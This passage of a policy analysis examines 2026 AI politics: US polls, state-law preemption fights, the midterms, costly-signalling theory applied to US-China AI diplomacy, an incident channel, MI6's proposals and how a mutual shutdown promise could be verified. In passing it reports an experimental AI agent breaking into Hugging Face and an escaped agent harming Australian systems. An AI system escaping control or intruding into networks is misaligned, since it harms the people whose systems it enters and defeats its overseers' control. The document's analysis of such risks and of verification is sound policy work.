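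The timing also suggests that politicians had little influence on voters' views. In February and March, before the summer's incidents, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. By the end of September, after the Hugging Face intrusion, the companies' warnings and Trump's reply, that figure was 53%.

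Politicians have not simply followed voters. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 77% of registered voters in May called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Congress still passed nothing, probably because few people were voting on the issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain reports a poll from around the same time in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named it among their two most important issues. Members of Congress could ignore a majority that gave the issue such low priority, especially when the industry cared about it a great deal.

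### Federal inaction and the fight over state laws

States began to fill the gap left by Congress well before Trump's second term. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, count more than 150 state bills on AI and algorithms between 2019 and 2022. They surveyed 129 state legislators and studied laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Republicans and Democrats cooperated easily at first because neither party had a settled position on AI. A bill's supporters could also attach it to an uncontroversial subject rather than a bitterly contested one such as policing. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised and legislators moved from studying AI to regulating it.

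The industry argues that because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, it may have to follow the strictest state's rules nationwide, which in effect lets California legislators decide what Texans can use. It also argues that dozens of conflicting reporting duties would cost money without making anyone safer. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, would solve these problems. But Congress has no comparable safety law to replace the state ones, so preemption alone would mostly remove rules.

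Republican leaders tried and failed twice in 2025 to add preemption of state AI laws to bills that Congress had to pass, according to *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from Trump's main tax and spending bill. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed in December.

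Trump signed an executive order that month directing David Sacks and the director of the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. The proposal had to leave certain state rules alone, such as those on child safety. The order also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order's effect on state laws depends on Congress passing the framework, judges siding with the task force, or states giving way to keep their funding.

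Governors of both parties have used Washington's position to justify their own. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and said the federal government was lagging. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, argued that an executive order could not override state legislation and promoted AI rules for his own state. Gavin Newsom issued his order on kill switches two days after Rand Paul blocked a federal measure on them.

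Trump's stance at most partly explains the state laws. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, when Biden's reporting duties for developers were still in force, and Colorado enacted an AI law the same year. Trump's stance probably gave governors a better argument for regulation that many already wanted. It may also have discouraged some states from legislating, but this effect is hard to measure because it would include bills that were never introduced.

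Polls partly support both sides of the preemption debate. In the Annenberg survey, 52% preferred the federal government to lead on AI regulation. But preemption was the least popular proposal in AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group that favours regulation. These results are consistent if voters want national rules but do not see a ban on state rules as a substitute.

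### Divisions inside both parties

The preemption dispute forced Republicans to choose between a president who wanted light rules and states that wanted to write their own. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes Trump's order as creating new divisions within his party as well as between the parties. Nathaniel Moran, John Kennedy and Josh Hawley all sponsored safety bills in 2026, while Paul resisted Kennedy's. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies and make them liable for harm. The institute is a conservative critic of preemption, so its wording deserves some caution, but the finding matches the national polls.

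Some of these Republicans now have unusual allies. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a backlash against AI that has put Sanders, a socialist senator, on the same side as Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Both think the industry has too much power, though they would probably disagree about creating a large federal department to police it.

Democrats were divided too. In 2024 Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it. Two years later Barack Obama urged his party to campaign on a plan for AI safety, children and jobs, as Superville and Tang reported. After the midterms, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) predicted in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the party would fracture because many different kinds of Democrats had won and agreed on little. Democrats can oppose Trump's position more easily than they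 can choose between mandatory testing, a shutdown power and a ban on superintelligence.

In Britain, broad backbench pressure has not been enough to change the government's position. By the end of July, according to Ahmed, more than 125 lawmakers supported the campaign to treat superintelligence as a security threat, but in September ministers still rejected both a kill switch and a ban.

### What the midterms showed

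Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credited the victory partly to the Democrats' use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, which seems to support the second view.

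That is much higher than the 6% who ranked AI among their top two issues in early summer. Some of the change may be real, given what happened in between. But the questions also differed, because voters could call any number of issues a major factor but could rank only two in their top two. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people oppose because of electricity bills, water and farmland. Of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 went against the industry. Someone who voted against the industry on one of these measures may have had no opinion on whether OpenAI should test its models before release.

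The campaign groups' record is just as hard to interpret. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by political committees focused on AI, of which pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. Two of the populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed a total of 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Hashim also concluded that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well.

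But campaign groups tend to pick opponents they think they can beat, and 2026 was a very bad year for Republicans. If each of the 11 had a 90% chance of losing without the groups' involvement, all of them would lose about 31% of the time. If the chance was 70%, that would happen only 2% of the time. Results in a landslide also tend to be correlated, so the chance of all 11 losing would be higher than these figures. To estimate the money's effect, researchers would have to compare the 11 with similar candidates whom nobody targeted.

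Politicians may respond to the record anyway. A senator who believes 11 candidates lost their elections because they opposed AI rules will be more careful, whether or not that is true. This might partly explain why the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines for outside audits a month after the vote, although officials had been working on reviews of frontier models since the spring.

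### The companies' warnings and who gains from rules

For years, opponents of AI rules could say that the people who wanted to slow the technology didn't understand it. That became harder to argue in September, when Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace. The next day Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for action to slow development "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". He could present regulation as something the industry itself thought necessary, while Trump had to explain why he trusted his own judgment over that of the people building the systems.

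The public took the warnings seriously even though it distrusts the people who gave them. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of respondents in the Politico poll thought the leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and only 26% called the warnings marketing. People may find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests.

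Critics reply that the appeal for regulation does not go against the developers' interests. Sacks called it a bid for regulatory capture, and Gage lists the claim that regulation entrenches incumbents among the beliefs of Leading the Future, the industry's main campaign network. The economic reasoning is sound, because a testing programme costs much the same whatever a company earns. A programme that costs $100 million a year takes 0.2% of revenue from a developer that earns $50 billion and 20% from one that earns $500 million. The larger company may be glad to pay if the rule keeps the smaller one from growing.

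This objection applies to some rules more than others. Start-ups have little to fear from the state laws or the AI Kill Switch Act until they approach the revenue thresholds. The objection is stronger against the baseline standards that California's advisers proposed for every AI company. A cap on model capabilities could even hurt the leading companies, since it would hold them at the limit while their rivals caught up.

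The donations don't fit the simple version of the theory either. Leading the Future's largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, who gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. If strict rules were plainly good for OpenAI, its president would have little reason to fund a campaign against them. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Large companies can also gain from a weak federal law that overrides stricter state ones, which is what Leading the Future wants. Because capture is possible, the details of any bill need close examination, whoever supports it.

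### What the new Congress can do

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass. Hashim wrote the day after the election that Democrats might have 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, a bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require 11 Republican senators and 29 representatives. Republicans are among the sponsors of the various safety bills, so some would vote for rules, but far fewer may be willing to defy the president.

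Without the president's signature, congressional committees can hold hearings and demand documents, including the voluntary framework that the White House has refused to publish and the evidence behind the June order against Anthropic. The majority can also refuse to pass a bill preempting state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight.

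Democrats could attach AI safety duties to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill, as Republicans tried to do with a measure to override state AI laws. He could still veto the bill, but that would hold up military spending. Democrats could also agree to override state laws, as Trump wants, in exchange for binding federal rules. The main question would then be whether states could set stricter rules than the federal standard. If they could not, and the standard was weak, California, New York and Illinois could have less protection than their own laws provide now.

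In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver what voters asked for. Waiting would give up two years of federal protection for the chance that a Democratic president signs a stronger law in 2029. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the models released in the next two years are and how much the states can do in the meantime.

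## What official positions signal to other countries

Foreign governments also follow these domestic arguments, because they have to guess what a rival or an ally will do about AI and can't rely on its diplomats' word. When Trump said in Doonbeg that "whoever wins AI wins", he was answering American reporters, but officials in Beijing could take the remark as evidence that he would not slow down. Laws are better evidence than remarks, because a government that makes its own companies test their models has to overcome their lobbyists first, while praising safety at a summit usually meets no opposition.

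### Costly signals

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) why states believe some statements and ignore others. A costly signal is a statement or act that is credible because a government that did not mean it would lose too much by making it. Fearon distinguished two kinds. A government sinks costs when it bears them immediately, whatever happens later, for example by moving troops to a border. It ties its hands when it will suffer only if it backs down, as when a leader makes a public threat and voters would punish a retreat. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but they are also more likely to end up in a war because they can't easily retreat.

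Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They added two kinds of cost to the theory, those that a government or company incurs in instalments and those that it can partly recover later. One of their examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic gave up early customers, which a company only pretending to care about safety would have been reluctant to do. A minister's statement that humans must stay in control of AI is cheap talk, since a government that intended to race would say the same.

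Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing is willing to restrain its developers. If a willing government would sign a declaration nine times in ten and an unwilling one eight times in ten, a signature raises Washington's estimate only to 22%. Now suppose a signal demands more of the sender, so that a willing government would still send it nine times in ten but an unwilling one only once in ten. That signal raises the estimate to 69%. In the race game with the higher risks, a country should hold back once it sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other will, so only the more demanding signal would change Washington's choice.

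The June order against Anthropic showed that Washington would stop an American model at some expense to an American company, but the signal was still hard to interpret. Because the order was aimed at foreigners, an ally might reasonably have concluded that the United States was willing to cut it off, and learned little about American views on safety.

### The summits from Seoul to New Delhi

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Outsiders could check whether a company had published a framework, but they could not easily check whether it had stayed within its limits, since each company chose its own limits and ran most of the tests.

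Most of the large American signatories published frameworks, and California later made such documents compulsory, which binds the companies much more tightly than a promise. The one Chinese signatory was Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still found no public framework from the company, and Z.ai had faced no obvious penalty for this. Its government did not enforce the promise, so signing committed the company to little.

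Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had any evident wish to hand that decision to a machine, so they gave up almost nothing by agreeing. Nobody can verify the promise, because states closely guard the software in their nuclear command systems. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and China's agreement two years later is a small example of restraint spreading. Such a statement can still help when both sides want the same thing and mainly need to know that the other does too.

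At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 countries, including China, had endorsed. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

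Vance's speech carried little political risk at home, where his party largely agreed with him, but it was believable because he had no obvious reason to pretend. The administration had also acted on the same view three weeks earlier by revoking Biden's executive order on AI. Other governments could learn from the revocation how little one president's order binds the next. The refusal to sign was informative too, because when nearly everyone signs a declaration, other governments can infer very little about a country's intentions from its signature and much more from a refusal.

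Later in the week of Vance's speech, the European Commission announced plans to withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm from AI, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The speech is very unlikely to have caused these changes, because the two governments must have been preparing them before he spoke. Both governments may have been responding to the same pressures, including the new administration's views.

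A year later, at the New Delhi summit, the United States did sign the declaration, which called for secure and trustworthy AI and relied on voluntary measures. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including Britain and China. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Evidently the United States had not changed its position since Paris and signed because the declaration required nothing it objected to.

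### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026, less than two weeks after the companies' call for a slower pace. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that the two countries set up a system to warn each other of AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he kept American export controls on chips out of the talks.

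China accepted the proposal. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese government calling them an AI dialogue. Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two governments had not agreed to limit the talks to machines more capable than any human.

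At the Trump-Xi summit, neither the United States nor China accepted any limit on what its companies may build. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add guardrails, by which he seems to have meant new rules for developers, because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

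An incident channel between the United States and China is easy to set up, but few of its terms are public. In mid-November neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Past experience with China suggests that these details matter. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries already had a line for such calls. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. They are probably right, because officials who have exchanged routine messages for a year will find it easier to send an urgent one.

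A government that uses the channel to report an escaped agent admits that one of its companies lost control, and it may reveal how capable the agent was. OpenAI took months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a government might be just as slow to tell a rival. A prompt and embarrassing warning would therefore be a more interesting signal than the agreement to create the channel, and much better evidence of good faith than either September statement. The other side could partly verify the warning by looking for traces of the agent on its own networks.

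Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If they do, each will learn what the other considers dangerous, but not whether the other acts on the results. The United States is in an awkward position because its own pre-release review is voluntary and its framework is secret.

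EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers far more decisions than the 2024 nuclear statement, but "involved" could mean that an officer approves each target or only that an officer approves the software once, and outsiders could not tell which.

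The more expensive signals between the United States and China mostly indicated competition instead. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on AI chips as a test of the improved relations. Such curbs cost American chipmakers sales, so Beijing has good reason to believe that Washington means to keep its lead. Washington can draw a similar conclusion from China's draft export controls of October, which would cost Chinese companies some foreign business. So far, the two governments have accepted very little expense to show each other that they would stop competing.

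### China's proposals and the UN dialogue

Xi's call for coordination follows several years of Chinese proposals for governing AI worldwide. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, supported international rules and an equal right to develop AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters.

China's proposal to create an international organisation is weak evidence that Beijing is willing to restrain its own developers, because a government that cared only about influence would have made the same offer. Creating the organisation would take money and diplomatic effort, but China would gain influence from hosting it, and developing countries would welcome Chinese help with AI. Washington's offers of American technology to allies on favourable terms, which it describes as protecting them, are weak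 evidence of restraint for the same reason.

The United Nations offers a forum that neither country controls. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue's first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and the resolution restricts both bodies to non-military AI. A country can take part without changing any law, so attendance is not a credible signal by Fearon's standard.

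The United States still objected, and in February 2026 it and Paraguay cast the only votes against the panel's members, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to two. Its vote lost the United States some goodwill among countries that want a say over a technology they mostly import. Like the refusal in Paris, the vote made the administration's dislike of international AI bodies very credible.

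The dialogue could be useful without binding anyone. Most countries have no frontier developer and no part in a meeting between Trump and Xi, but an escaped agent can still harm their systems, as one harmed Australia's. For instance, they could use the dialogue to agree on what an incident report should contain. A common form would make it easier to notice which governments never file one.

### MI6 and the Dumfries House Principles

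Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, wants Britain to have its own arrangement with China. At the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026, she said the two countries could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing and human control without agreeing on everything else, according to *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026). She said China still posed a challenge to British security, but that its government had a "valuable voice" because Chinese laboratories lead in open-weight models. Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months.

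She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. She argued that release is "a one-way door" because companies cannot recall a released model. This is true mainly of open-weight models. She also wanted developers to give defenders priority when a model is good at attacking, and to keep a person at the point of decision.

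The speech carried some political risk, since MI6 chiefs seldom speak in public and one who recommends working with Beijing invites criticism at home. But it did not commit Britain to anything, and Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026) notes that she announced neither an agreement nor a timetable for a hotline. The next day Jonathan Reynolds ruled out a legal duty to test. A request for voluntary testing is compatible with his position, but a Chinese official could fairly ask why companies in Shanghai should accept outside testers when Britain will not require companies in London to do so.

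Britain's spending on AISI is a more convincing signal than the speech, because the government pays for it every year and the institute publishes results that others can check. But the amount is small, at 0.004% of global AI spending according to Metreweli (Constantin, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, 2026). Britain will have another chance to act on her proposals in 2027, when it plans to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a global AI agreement (Inquisitr, *MI6 chief Blaise Metreweli warns of 'potentially catastrophic risks' from AI*, 2026).

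In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli (2026) also praised the "quiet channels" through which her service talks to adversaries. Fearon's theory explains why such channels are both useful and limited. Private promises are weaker because a leader can back out of them without being embarrassed in front of voters. But officials can privately share facts that they would never publish, such as the location of a runaway agent, and the other side can check those facts for itself.

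The day before the speech, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles at a reception held by King Charles. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had helped develop them since the King's gathering in September. The principles call for "prudence at the frontier" and human accountability, but *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

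*King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ten principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. This makes them weaker than the Seoul commitments, which at least named 16 companies and gave them a deadline. Without a list of signatories, nobody can accuse a particular company of breaking its promise. George Osborne of OpenAI welcomed the principles and said safety should set the pace of progress. The companies Ditchley names are all American or American-owned, so Chinese developers can learn little from the principles about what their rivals would give up.

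### Whether restraint spreads

Supporters of binding rules often say that one country's restraint will encourage others to follow, while opponents say it will invite others to overtake. Liz Kendall took the second view when she was Britain's technology secretary. According to RUSI, the London defence think tank that hosted her speech, she said that if Britain retreated from progress, it would leave AI "to be exploited by other nations to their advantage".

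Earlier arms control offers some support to each side. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and invited Moscow to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty. But after President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own. It had signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but the treaty had no inspections.

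Bush gave up weapons that both militaries found increasingly troublesome, and he asked for a specific response. The Soviet leaders who cheated on biological weapons thought they had something to gain and were unlikely to be caught. Frontier AI is much more like the Soviet case, because a model is valuable and a developer can train it in secret.

The record on AI itself is short. South Korea adopted a law similar to the EU's, and New York and Illinois followed California, so rules do spread among governments that are not each other's main rivals. There is little sign that the United States and China imitate each other. China's early rules for chatbots did not lead Congress to pass any, and Beijing did not drop its rules after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Both governments seem to regulate mainly for domestic reasons.

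The companies' September call to slow down came closest to a test, but Amodei had combined it with a request to curb China's AI, so Beijing had no separate offer of restraint to answer. A government that wanted a better test could copy Bush, for instance by stopping one kind of training for 60 days, letting outsiders confirm this, and extending the pause only if the other country did the same.

Kendall's warning about being overtaken combines two effects. A rival that keeps its present speed will catch up with a country that slows down, which is a real disadvantage of slowing down. The claim that restraint also leads a rival to speed up is harder to support, since Chinese developers are already short of chips and have strong commercial reasons to work quickly. They could not respond to an American pause by doubling their computing power. The Chinese government might still give AI more money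 and electricity if the lead suddenly looked within reach.

Neither claim holds in general. Restraint seems most likely to spread when it is visible, comes with a specific request, and can be reversed quickly if no other country follows.

### What verification would have to show

A mutual shutdown promise would be a harder test than any of these statements. If the United States and China each promised to stop a dangerous type of system after either suffered a serious loss of control, inspectors would have to establish several facts before either country could rely on the other.

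| What inspectors must establish | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large computing sites are | Satellite images, electricity use, records of chip sales | Smuggled chips and disguised sites |
| What the chips are doing | Records kept by the chips, compared with the developer's logs | Needs tamper-proof hardware and access to secrets |
| That a particular system has stopped | Inspectors in the data centre, a fall in power use | A copy may run elsewhere |
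| That the government can compel its developers | A published law and joint drills | Military systems may be exempt |

Satellites can help with the first row, but with a lot of uncertainty. Epoch AI's high estimate for the site in Inner Mongolia was almost four times its low estimate. For the second row, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later compare the snapshots with the developer's account of the training run. This would be better at catching large, forbidden training runs than at catching someone using a finished model.

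The third row may be the most difficult. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side's inspectors could watch the other destroy its share. But a model with 2 trillion parameters fits on a few ordinary storage drives, so inspectors could never show that no copy survived. They could show that no large site was running the model or training a successor. A credible promise would therefore have to be about how large numbers of chips are used rather than whether a file exists.

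Inspections must also be quick enough to detect a violation before the violator gains an advantage. In early December, the best public Chinese model was 93 days behind the best public American one. If the United States stopped all development and China secretly continued at its usual speed, China would catch up in 93 days, or in about 47 if AI doubled the speed of its research.

Suppose China had declared 50 large sites and was cheating at one, and inspectors chose ten at random each month. They would have a 20% chance of finding the violation in any month and a 49% chance over three months. To have a 90% chance over three months, they would have to visit 27 sites a month. This assumes that inspectors always recognise forbidden work and that every site is on the list, so the real task would be harder. Continuous monitoring by equipment that both sides trusted would be much better than visits,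 but such equipment does not yet exist at that scale.

Both countries would have to let foreign inspectors near their most valuable secrets. There is a small precedent. Lin reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to that of its own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company can make it withhold customer data and details of how its models are built. Each country would need to set much stricter limits for inspectors from a rival state.

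Even perfect inspections would not help if a government could not make its own developers stop. In early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government could cite a law under which it would shut down an experimental system like the one that broke into Hugging Face. Each would therefore have reason to doubt the other's promise even before inspections began.
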